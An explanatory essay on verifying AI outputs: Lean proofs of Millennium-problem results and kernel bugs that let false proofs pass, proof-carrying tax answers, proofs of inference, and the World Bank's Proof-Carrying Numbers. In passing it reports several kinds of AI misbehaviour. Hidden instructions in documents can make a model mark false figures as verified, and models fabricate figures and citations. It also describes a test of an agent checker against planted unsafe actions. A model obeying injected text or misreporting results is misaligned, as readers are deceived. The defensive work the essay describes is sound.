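The kernel is a program, and in July 2026 people found two ways to make it accept false theorems. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this method worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect people who used Comparator.

The other was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows,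 and reported the bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Comparator would not have caught this fault on its default settings. It can also run proofs through nanoda, a separate kernel that did not have the same fault. A second kernel makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda had an unrelated bug, since fixed, and that Kumar demonstrated that one proof could exploit both.

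OpenAI built its Navier–Stokes formalisation with a version of Lean from August 21, after both fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) lists a further tightening of the kernel's rules for data types in that version. Anyone can also recheck the old files whenever someone finds a new bug, which is an advantage over a referee's opinion.

### The force in the theorem

The Clay Institute's description offers four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one solves the problem. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, the flow breaks down for some smooth starting state and smooth force. A and C concern unlimited space, while B and D concern a space that repeats itself. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to A and B and others to C and D, and proved C and D.

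The September theorem establishes only that, for every viscosity, some smooth force and some smooth starting state lead to a breakdown. Many readers of the headline will have understood something stronger, that a fluid can blow up by itself, but the theorem leaves open the possibility that an undisturbed fluid never does. OpenAI mentioned the force openly in its announcement.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean version of the proof. This is the stronger theorem, because zero counts as a smooth force. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller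 scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

| | September theorem | November theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by | OpenAI's agents | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with AI |
| Outside force | A suitable smooth force | None |
| Does it show that an undisturbed fluid can blow up? | No | Yes |
| Lean proof | Yes | Yes |

Both theorems are true and have certificates. A citizen who knew only that "the Navier–Stokes result is checked in Lean" could not tell which theorem this referred to. The theorems differ in whether the formal statement lets the prover choose a force, and a reader has to notice that and understand why it matters.

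The gap is wider when somebody draws a practical conclusion. The theorem would not support a speaker at a hearing on flood defences who argued that weather forecasts are worthless because AI has proved that the equations behind them break down. According to Quanta Magazine, the result has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that even a proof of blowup would not radically change how scientists model the weather or the climate. Forecasters already know from long experience where their computer models work and fail.

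### When the formal statement is wrong or too weak

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The obvious one-line version in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. A system asked to prove or refute it could give a valid refutation, and a careless press office could then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

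An expert would spot that slip immediately, but other statements take much longer to read. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most exotic ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. This is reasonable evidence when a theorem claims to give a complete list, because a mistake in one entry would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence when a mistaken definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

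Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but is not the announced one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code that Xena examined or reports on. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper beside a successful Lean check could easily assume that the check covered the paper.

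The quantum Yang–Mills proof is better documented, because a committee examined it after it had passed the machine check. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Yang and Mills wrote down the original type of theory in 1954. Physicists now use a theory of this type to describe the strong nuclear force. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that a quantum version exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the material before its release. Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written argument.

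They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues conclude that for such a problem the computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. The original check was sound, but without readers who knew what physicists mean by "Yang–Mills theory", the weaker theorem would have been accepted as proof of the stronger claim.

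During the review, other mathematicians could not examine a proof that OpenAI had already announced, and they objected. On November 5, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, while 1,147 pages of written material would have to wait. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. It still thought a short, fixed delay was useful, but accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it.

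### Understanding and credit

A proof can pass every check before anyone understands it. Tao ranked three results from November by how well people had "digested" them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The unforced Navier–Stokes paper had a clear general strategy but still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge had also used an internal AI model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but that proof existed only as an enormous body of Lean code, and readers were still trying to extract its strategy. People can assert the theorem on the basis of the code, but the code gives them little help in explaining to one another why the theorem holds. Jülich asked for certificates mainly so that people could give each other such explanations.

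Lean also cannot establish who deserves credit. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams behind the September results relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular flows by stacking infinitely many smooth layers into a "cascade". Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so their results did not meet the Clay Institute's conditions. The AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the combined force smooth. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

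The dispute between the two teams is harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their work, and a statement by Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had accessed that work and benefited from it. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing rumours about a solved Millennium problem, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and offered a joint announcement.

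Evidence about whether the agents had the idea themselves or took it from someone else would have to come from access logs, training data and dated drafts. The Lean files record which earlier theorems a proof uses, but they would look the same either way. The Yang–Mills committee faced the same limit. It accepted the result and found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind it.

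### The price of a proof and the chance to object

Until recently, writing a formal proof was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI has made this much easier, and the remaining human work is mostly reading the statements being proved.

| Work | What it took |
|---|---|
| Finding the Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents at once, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output |
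| Writing and verifying the Lean version | 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra |
| Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | A borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory |
| Reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | A few lines of code |
| Reading the statement of the group classification | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Reviewing the Yang–Mills theorem | Five experts, for about a month |

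Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the September effort at several million dollars. Even checking a finished proof can take more computing power than an outsider has. When the blogger at Xena tried to check the Fermat proof, the computer ran out of memory, and the blogger refused to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a larger machine. The independent check therefore depended on equipment from the company whose claim was being checked.

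A layperson with a suitable computer can rerun a check, but it will normally give the same result as before. The objections that led to corrections in 2026 came from people who could read Lean or knew the field. Kumar and Gopinathan got a faulty kernel repaired, and Gross's committee got a weak test replaced. Someone without that training can still ask a company or a newspaper useful questions: whether the Lean file states the headline theorem, who outside the company has read the statement, whether anyone else has compiled the code, and which axioms it uses. The company is not obliged to answer. Few public disputes depend on a statement as exact as a theorem, although a written rule about who qualifies for a benefit can come fairly close.

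## Proofs that an answer follows a written rule

Many claims in public life apply a rule to somebody's circumstances, for example that a family owes a certain tax or that a pensioner does not qualify for a heating grant. If the rule is exact enough, an AI system can attach a proof that its answer follows from the rule and the stated facts. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call this proof-carrying output in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. The idea extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from programs to individual AI answers.

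1. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a decidable predicate φ. This is a test on the inputs x and the output y that always finishes, with 1 for yes or 0 for no.
2. A person supplies the inputs as signed documents and multiple-choice selections. The AI system returns y with a machine-checkable proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
3. Whoever wants to use the answer runs an independent validator on the proof.
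4. Before acting, that person or organisation records a commitment on an append-only ledger, which people can add to but not alter. The commitment covers the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time.
5. The person or organisation acts on the answer, and reveals the proof only during an audit.

### A tax bill

Take an invented tax law: "A resident owes 20% of income above £12,000, less £500 for each dependent child. The tax is never less than zero." Write e for income, c for the number of dependent children and t for the tax, and let b = 0.2 × (e − 12,000) − 500c. In logic, the rule is:

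φ((e, c), t) = 1 exactly when (b > 0 and t = b) or (b ≤ 0 and t = 0).

A resident with two dependent children declares an income of £32,000, and the assistant answers that the tax is £3,000. The proof must show that b = 0.2 × 20,000 − 1,000 = 3,000, which is positive and equal to t, so the first half of the rule holds. If the assistant answered £2,900, neither half would hold, and a sound validator would reject any supposed proof.

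Now suppose the resident also earned £8,000 in rent and left it out. The tax on £40,000 is 0.2 × 28,000 − 1,000 = £4,600, so the bill is £1,600 too low, but the proof is still valid for the declared income. The employer's signature on the pay statement doesn't help, because the statement is genuine but doesn't cover rent. Avni and colleagues treat the authenticity of inputs as a separate problem. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a related design in which a policy check accepts only facts signed by an outside source. That check would stop a forged pay statement, but somebody would still have to know about the rent to notice that it was missing.

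Another problem is that people can disagree about who counts as a "dependent". A 19-year-old student who comes home only for the holidays may or may not count, but the logic receives only the number 2, so someone has already decided the disputed case before the proof begins. The tax office could also formalise its own law wrongly, for instance by omitting a limit on the number of children, and every proof would then correctly apply the wrong rule. Avni and colleagues also treat the correctness of the specification as out of scope.

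They also exclude free prose, because the predicate must be written either in a restricted logic where "every" and "some" range over limited sets or in a logic for measurements recorded over a limited time. A benefit rule that depends on whether someone "made reasonable efforts to find work" would fit neither logic unless a legislature replaced the phrase with something countable.

### Three case studies

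Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, self-driving cars and transparency in recommendations. They used Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and signal temporal logic, which expresses conditions on measurements over time. A rule for a car might require its speed to fall below 15 km/h within two seconds whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres. The car's sensor log has the same role as the pay statement. If the sensors never registered the pedestrian, the log satisfies the rule and the proof succeeds. For recommendations, an authority would first have to define transparency in logic, and people seem likely to argue more over that definition than over a tax band.

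Avni and colleagues propose that authorities publish small language models to produce the proofs. These models would be trained on standard scenarios paired with proofs. They wouldn't have to be reliable, since the validator rejects failed attempts.

### What the ledger adds, and when the public sees the proof

A commitment usually relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. Adding a random number to the file stops outsiders from guessing a taxpayer's income by trying every plausible figure. At the audit, the organisation hands over the file, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and reruns the validator. The record includes the validator's version so that the auditor can tell whether that version had a fault like those in Lean's kernel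 in July 2026.

Avni and colleagues reasonably regard this record, rather than the proofs, as their main contribution to security. When a rule is public, decidable and as simple as the tax example, residents can run φ on their own figures and don't need a proof. But without the record, they cannot show what an organisation knew when it acted. The ledger makes it hard for the organisation to deny later what the AI system told it, or to claim a check that it never ran.

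The system is much less useful during a public dispute. Suppose a council uses it to refuse 400 housing grants, and a tenants' group suspects that the refusals are wrong. The group can find 400 fingerprints on the ledger, but these show only that the council committed to something before each decision. If the audit comes a year later, the deadline for appeals may have passed. The council has a good reason to keep the proofs secret, since they concern private incomes, but it could at least send each tenant the proof with the refusal.

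Cryptography offers a way to publish more. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates logical rules into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "a = b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. A range check such as "b > 0" gives 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't. Under this translation the tax rule becomes

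[(0 if b > 0, otherwise 1) + (t − b)²] × [(0 if b ≤ 0, otherwise 1) + t²].

For the resident above, b is 3,000, and the expression gives:

| Answer t | First bracket | Second bracket | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 9,000,000 | 0 | Accepted |
| 2,900 | 0 + 10,000 | 1 + 8,410,000 | About 84 billion | Rejected |
| 0 | 0 + 9,000,000 | 1 + 0 | 9,000,000 | Rejected |

A zero-knowledge proof can convince anyone that such an expression equals zero without revealing the private numbers in it. The council could publish one with every refusal, and the tenants' group could check all 400 the same day. Each tenant would still have to confirm that the council had used the right income.

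### Certifying the steps around a chatbot

Most chatbot answers are prose, which proof-carrying output does not cover. George Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* presents a framework that uses Lean to certify the exact steps around a language model but leaves the model itself unverified. Koomullil calls this computational verification. The framework does not attempt semantic verification, which would establish that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct about the world.

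In the tax example, a language model might read the income from a scanned pay statement. Lean could certify the calculation, and the certificate would list "the model read the statement correctly" as a named assumption, so a doubter would at least know where to look. If only some of the claims in an answer can be certified, the framework releases those and logs the ones it dropped.

Koomullil also tested certificates for AI agents that act on files. Before each action, Lean checked whether it met formal safety conditions. The check blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, short of the 95% target, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. It blocked none of the legitimate actions that looked destructive. The logs of the attacks that got through showed which conditions needed extending, so the test measured a specification gap unusually directly, though only in a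 small test environment.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related check to companies that run chatbots, and announced its general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The customer supplies a policy, such as a bank's lending rules, and the service uses formal logic to test the chatbot's answers against it. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service uses a language model to translate the written policy into formal rules. Under Avni and colleagues' scheme, a tax office would publish an official formal rule, whereas with the AWS service a private company approves a machine translation of its own document.

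AWS reports "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct responses. It repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026) without describing the test. The phrase could mean that the check recognises 99% of correct answers, in which case a buyer would also need to know how many wrong answers it approves.

Translation into logic is probably the weakest step. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 machine translations of 197 problems. In 260 of them (27%), the logic solver gave the expected verdict even though the translation was not equivalent to the reference version. For example, a translated tax rule that wrongly omits a limit of three children still gives the right bill for a family with two. The researchers, some of them at AWS, did not test the commercial service, so 27% is not its error rate.

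They trained a language model to spot such mistranslations. It scores a faithful translation above an unfaithful one about 96% of the time, whereas the solver's verdict alone does no better than chance. But the model's judgement is still statistical, whereas AWS advertises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and it now helps customers refine policies using tests written in ordinary language. A borrower who gets a "validated" answer from the bank's chatbot can complain to the bank, but would not normally see the formal policy.

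### Receipts and proofs of inference

A resident may also want to know which AI system produced an answer. A signed receipt is the simplest certificate for this. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a receipt that records the system, the organisation that deployed it, the times of creation and expiry, and a fingerprint of the exact text. The recipient can detect any later change to the text, but a valid receipt does not show that the content is safe or follows a policy. Le Ray (2025), in *Policy-Governed RAG*, proposes receipts that also tie an answer to its cited evidence. Le Ray says the receipts do not guarantee that an answer is true, and presents the paper's performance figures as targets for a system that is not deployed.

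A receipt also depends on an honest signer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". A provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model can still sign a receipt naming the expensive one. A cryptographic proof of inference is meant to rule this out.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It usually restates the model in exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results can vary with the software and the way the provider batches requests.
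3. After an answer, a prover shows that the arithmetic leads from the prompt to the output. Much of this work uses the sumcheck protocol. To confirm a sum of about a billion terms, the checker sends some 30 random challenges, each of which halves the remaining problem, and a false total almost certainly fails.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof can run the check.

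If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, as a way for users to detect a substituted model or a tampered reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds that outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. That would be valuable for public oversight, because a safety report may otherwise describe a different model from the one in public use.

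Proving times have fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists an older system, zkLLM, at 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on a model more than twice as large. These times come from different hardware and different kinds of proof, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Size of proof |
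|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | 18.8 MB |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU resources of ordinary inference, and checking one of its proofs takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. This overhead would be trivial for a decision about a housing grant but prohibitive for every message to a popular chatbot.

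A proof can cover less than its description suggests. Pogorelec describes FlashProve as proving that "one specific language model generated one specific reply". But Solberg, who built the rival system, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that the system does not check random sampling, the usual way chatbots choose their words. Anthropic proved the protocol sound in Lean, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

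Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, but they apply only if the provider serves a whole-number version of the model. That version's top choice of next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs also leak information about the weights, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

Song instead checks random samples of the computation the provider ran. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, enough to change "qualifies" to "does not qualify". Lowering this tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

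None of these proofs shows by itself when an answer was produced. To establish that, the user can send a fresh random number with the question, which stops the provider from reusing an old reply, or the provider can put a commitment on a ledger. If the assistant wrongly tells the resident that the tax is £2,800, even a complete proof of inference shows only that the committed model gave that answer to that question. Song also excludes the truth of anything the model looks up with outside tools, so an assistant that consulted last year's tax table could still attach a valid proof.

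## Figures checked against official statistics

A proof of inference can show which model produced an answer, but not whether the figures in the answer are right. Many public arguments depend on official figures such as growth or unemployment rates, and chatbots have been poor at quoting them. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7 economies from 2018 to 2025, as given in the Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request within one conversation, and 17% when they started a new conversation each time. When they gave it the publication itself, it was right 14% of the time, though they tried this only five times. The wrong figures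 looked reasonable, so most readers would not have noticed them. Newer models may do better.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a certificate for such figures. Under PCN, a chatbot's display marks a figure as verified only if it matches a record in a trusted database. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, borrowed the name from Necula's proof-carrying code.

### From the database to the mark

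1. A retriever looks up the user's question in a database and returns a set of "structured claims". Each is a record of one official figure, and I call them records here to avoid confusion with the claims in the answer.
2. The language model writes the answer. It puts each figure from the data inside a tag that carries the record's identifier.
3. The display software finds the record and compares its value with the figure in the text. A declared policy sets how closely they must agree.
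4. If they agree, the display adds a mark. If they don't, it adds a warning. A figure without a tag is "bare" and appears with neither.

In Solatorio's main example, a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The record has seven fields.

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | clm_7ef6 |
| Indicator | GDP growth |
| Entity | Philippines |
| Time | 2024 |
| Reference value | 5.7 |
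| Unit | % |
| Metadata | Further details, such as the version of the dataset |

The display checks each figure because the model can't be relied on to do it. In the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio points out that a model told to use only the data provided may still round a figure or restate it in a way that changes its meaning. If the model marked its own figures as verified, it could mark a wrong one. Someone could also hide instructions in a document the model reads, causing it to print "verified" after a false figure. Under PCN, the display determines each figure's status from the comparison alone and ignores any such words or symbols in the text.

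If the model types a tick after a bare figure, the software still treats the figure as unverified, but readers see the tick and may think the figure was checked. The display therefore has to remove such symbols or use a mark that plain text cannot imitate.

### How closely the figures must agree

A policy can allow one or more of four kinds of match:

- **Exact:** the displayed figure equals the reference value.
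- **Rounded:** the two figures are equal after the software rounds both to a set number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** the figure equals the reference value once the software applies an approved scale, such as "K" for thousands.
- **Tolerance:** the figure lies within a set distance of the reference value, and the text includes a word such as "about".

With a reference value of 5.7%, the first two kinds give these results:

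| Figure in the answer | Exact | Rounded to one decimal | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5.69% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 6% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6.4% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 6.6% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The 6.4% passes the whole-number policy because the formula rounds both figures to 6. Any figure from 5.5% to just under 6.5% would also pass. The 6.4% would then be a fabricated value with a mark, which Solatorio writes cannot happen, and a reader would assume that the ".4" was official. The software could prevent this by rounding only the reference value and requiring the displayed figure to equal the result, so that 6% would pass and 6.4% would fail.

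Exact matching has the opposite problem, because it flags figures that have been correctly rounded. The World Bank's database stores Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412%, so when the model in Solatorio's demonstration wrote 5.69%, the exact policy flagged it. It would also have flagged 5.7%, which Solatorio gives as the official figure. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses and matching to one decimal place for economic growth, which seems sensible.

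The flagged sentence also contained a mistake that no policy would have caught. The model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the record it had retrieved didn't mention a projection. With rounding to two decimals, the figure would have received its mark and the word "projected" would have stayed.

Large sums are hard to match too. Solatorio's sample instructions to the model give Philippine GDP in 2020 as $361,751,145,451.597. A newspaper would print "$362 billion", which fails an exact match. It also fails an alias match, because 362 times a billion is not exactly the stored value, and rounding to decimal places doesn't help. "About $362 billion" would pass a tolerance of 0.1%, but tolerances can also give odd results. A tolerance of 5% around 5.7% runs from 5.415% to 5.985%, so it rejects "about 6%", while the whole-number policy accepts 6.4%.

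### What the guarantees cover

Solatorio proves soundness, meaning that every marked figure matches some record under the policy. The completeness result guarantees a mark for a matching figure if the model has tagged it with the right identifier, but a correct figure without a tag gets none. The protocol is "fail-closed", meaning that a figure with a missing, invented or mismatched record counts as unverified. A stricter policy can remove marks but never add them. An optional extension lets data providers sign their records so that the software can detect tampering.

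The matching rules compare only the value, after converting it to the record's unit. They do not check the entity, indicator or time. Suppose the model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024" and tags the figure with the Philippine record. The figure receives a mark because the identifier is valid and the values agree. It would also receive a mark if the model wrote "the Philippine economy shrank by 5.7%".

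A reader can catch the first mistake by hovering over the mark, if the display shows which country the record describes. Software could look for the country's name in the sentence, but a sentence comparing two countries would contain both names. Checking what a sentence means requires a method much less predictable than comparing two numbers.

### Choosing which true figures to show

Even a correct sentence with correctly tagged figures can mislead. For example, a government's assistant could write that the country's unemployment rate fell from 9% in 2020 to 6% in 2024, while an opposition party's assistant could write that it rose from 5% in 2019 to 6% in 2024. If all these figures match the official record, every figure in both answers would be marked.

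The choice of indicator matters as much as the choice of years. If GDP grows by 2% and the population by 3%, output per person falls by about 1%, so a minister could quote the growth in GDP and a critic the fall in output per person. Such choices can be unintentional. A user who asks "How much has unemployment fallen since 2020?" has already chosen a flattering starting year, and a helpful assistant will probably use it.

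PCN can't check figures that an answer leaves out. A practical remedy is to show the full series beside any comparison. The World Bank's chatbot can already draw such charts, and users need no training to ask for one, but they have to suspect that something is missing.

The official series may be wrong. The World Bank reports that mobile phone data showed 2.4 times as many visitors to one resort area in Kazakhstan as the official figures did. A chatbot that quoted the official count would still have passed the check. Official figures also change. The World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators* (2026) describes the quarterly update of July 1, which included revisions to earlier data. A figure that matched in June could fail the same check in July, so the record should include the dataset's version.

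### Where people can see the marks

The clearest case of PCN in use in late 2026 is Data360 Chat, which uses the World Bank's development data to answer questions. The Bank's *User guide* calls it "the World Bank deployment", meaning the Bank's own version of an open-source chatbot that other institutions can run with their own data. The documentation for the Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* lists PCN as an optional feature.

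It is not clear how many members of the public have seen the marks. The README of the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* names Bank staff, partners and developers as the intended audience. The software has a guest mode, but each deployment's administrator chooses whether to enable it, according to the Bank's *Getting started*. The Bank's public Data360 portal is labeled beta, and its menu does not list a chatbot.

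PCN seems to be little used outside the World Bank. The Bank's code repository for PCN shows five stars and two forks, and Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/data360* lists 84 downloads of the package for Data360. No other institution seems to have announced that it uses PCN. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP* describes a public server that lets outside AI applications connect to the Bank's data. People who connect this way get the same data, but they see marks only if their application has PCN built into its display.

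Data360 Chat also simplifies Solatorio's scheme, which distinguishes a figure that fails its check from one that nobody tagged. The World Bank's *Data analysis (Data360)* lists only two typical badges, "verified" and "unverified", and the second covers any figure without a matching result from the database. A user would surely want to know whether a figure contradicts the official data or was never checked.

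The Bank is inconsistent about what the badge means. *Data analysis* warns that PCN is "not legal or audit sign-off" and does not replace the reader's judgement. But the chatbot's main documentation page introduces the badges under the heading "See which numbers you can trust". This heading makes users more likely to take a badge as approval of the whole answer, a mistake Solatorio's paper warns about.

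### The cost of reliable marks

The software checks each figure by looking up its identifier and making one comparison, so the checking time grows in proportion to the number of figures in the answer. Solatorio considers this delay negligible compared with the time the model takes to write the answer.

Preparing the data takes the most work, because someone has to define each indicator, record its unit and source, and keep it up to date. The World Bank recommends validating data at every stage and training staff in data quality. Solatorio adds that some institutions may hesitate to supply records if they fear liability for how chatbots use them. A city council whose bus timings are in a scanned report would have to do all this work before residents saw any marks.

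The resident would then find that PCN doesn't cover the main claim. The two averages, 25 and 22 minutes, could be in the database, but the 12% fall is calculated from them. The protocol so far covers only stored figures, and Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to future work. This also matters for Data360 Chat. The Bank advises AI agents to answer questions about rankings and comparisons with tools that return compact summaries, but its ready-made PCN package collects records only from the tool that returns raw data. Developers can add the other tools, as Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/core* explains, but until they do, figures from the recommended tools may lack marks.

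The scheme also depends on how often models tag their figures. Solatorio reports that early experiments suggest "reasonable recall" with prompting or light further training, but gives no numbers. If a model tagged only half of its correct figures, readers would see so many unmarked ones that they might stop treating a missing mark as a warning. Solatorio leaves user studies to future work, and nobody else seems to have tested how people respond to the marks.

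StatGPT, the IMF's own system, avoids tagging by having the language model translate the user's question into a query to a statistical agency, then returning the published figure exactly. This prevents copying errors, but if the model queries the wrong indicator, the system returns an accurate figure that doesn't answer the question. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) describes pilots by the Open Knowledge Foundation with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay, in which users could trace a chatbot's answers to the underlying datasets. The foundation's field guide concludes that AI connected to public data also needs clear data definitions and human experts to prevent misreadings. An official at Uruguay's digital government agency was more worried about the running cost of the language models.

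### Disputing a marked figure

A layperson can check one of these marks more easily than a Lean file, because anyone who can open the source can compare the two numbers and see which country and year they belong to. This is also easier than searching a long document for the passage behind a link.

It is harder for users to get an answer, the matching policy or an official figure changed. Users of Data360 Chat can rate an answer and send feedback to the people who run it, but the documentation contains no promise of a correction. The application or the data provider sets the matching policy, and Solatorio gives users no say in it. Someone who thinks the official figure is wrong has to take that up with the statistics office. In Kazakhstan, the phone data, which few citizens could have assembled themselves, did lead to a parliamentary decree that requires mobile operators to share data with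 the national statistics bureau from 2026.

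## Citations in AI search answers and reports

Anyone who searches the web has probably seen an AI answer with links, though most people will never see a PCN badge. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its ordinary results, reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). For many of them, a link is the only certificate they have ever seen with an AI answer. A link is a weak certificate because it points to a page, or at best a passage, and leaves the reader to work out whether the page supports the answer.

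### How an answer gets its links

Most AI search tools find pages first and write afterwards, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

1. The software turns the user's question into one or more web searches.
2. It fetches matching pages and gives their text to the language model along with the question.
3. The model writes the answer and puts markers after its sentences to indicate which pages it used.

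Nothing in the third step ensures that the sentence matches the page it cites. The model generates the marker the same way it generates the words, so it can cite the right page but misstate the fact, or cite one page for a fact that came from another.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a simple one for an experiment by sending ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and attaching the top results as citations. Such links may help a reader, but they provide no provenance, because the answer did not come from those pages.

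Models sometimes seem to make up web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the dead links from four of OpenAI's older search models and found no sign that any of the pages had ever existed. Outsiders usually can't tell how a system produced a given link. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) think Google's system may write an Overview first and then look for pages that agree with it, but they had no way to test this.

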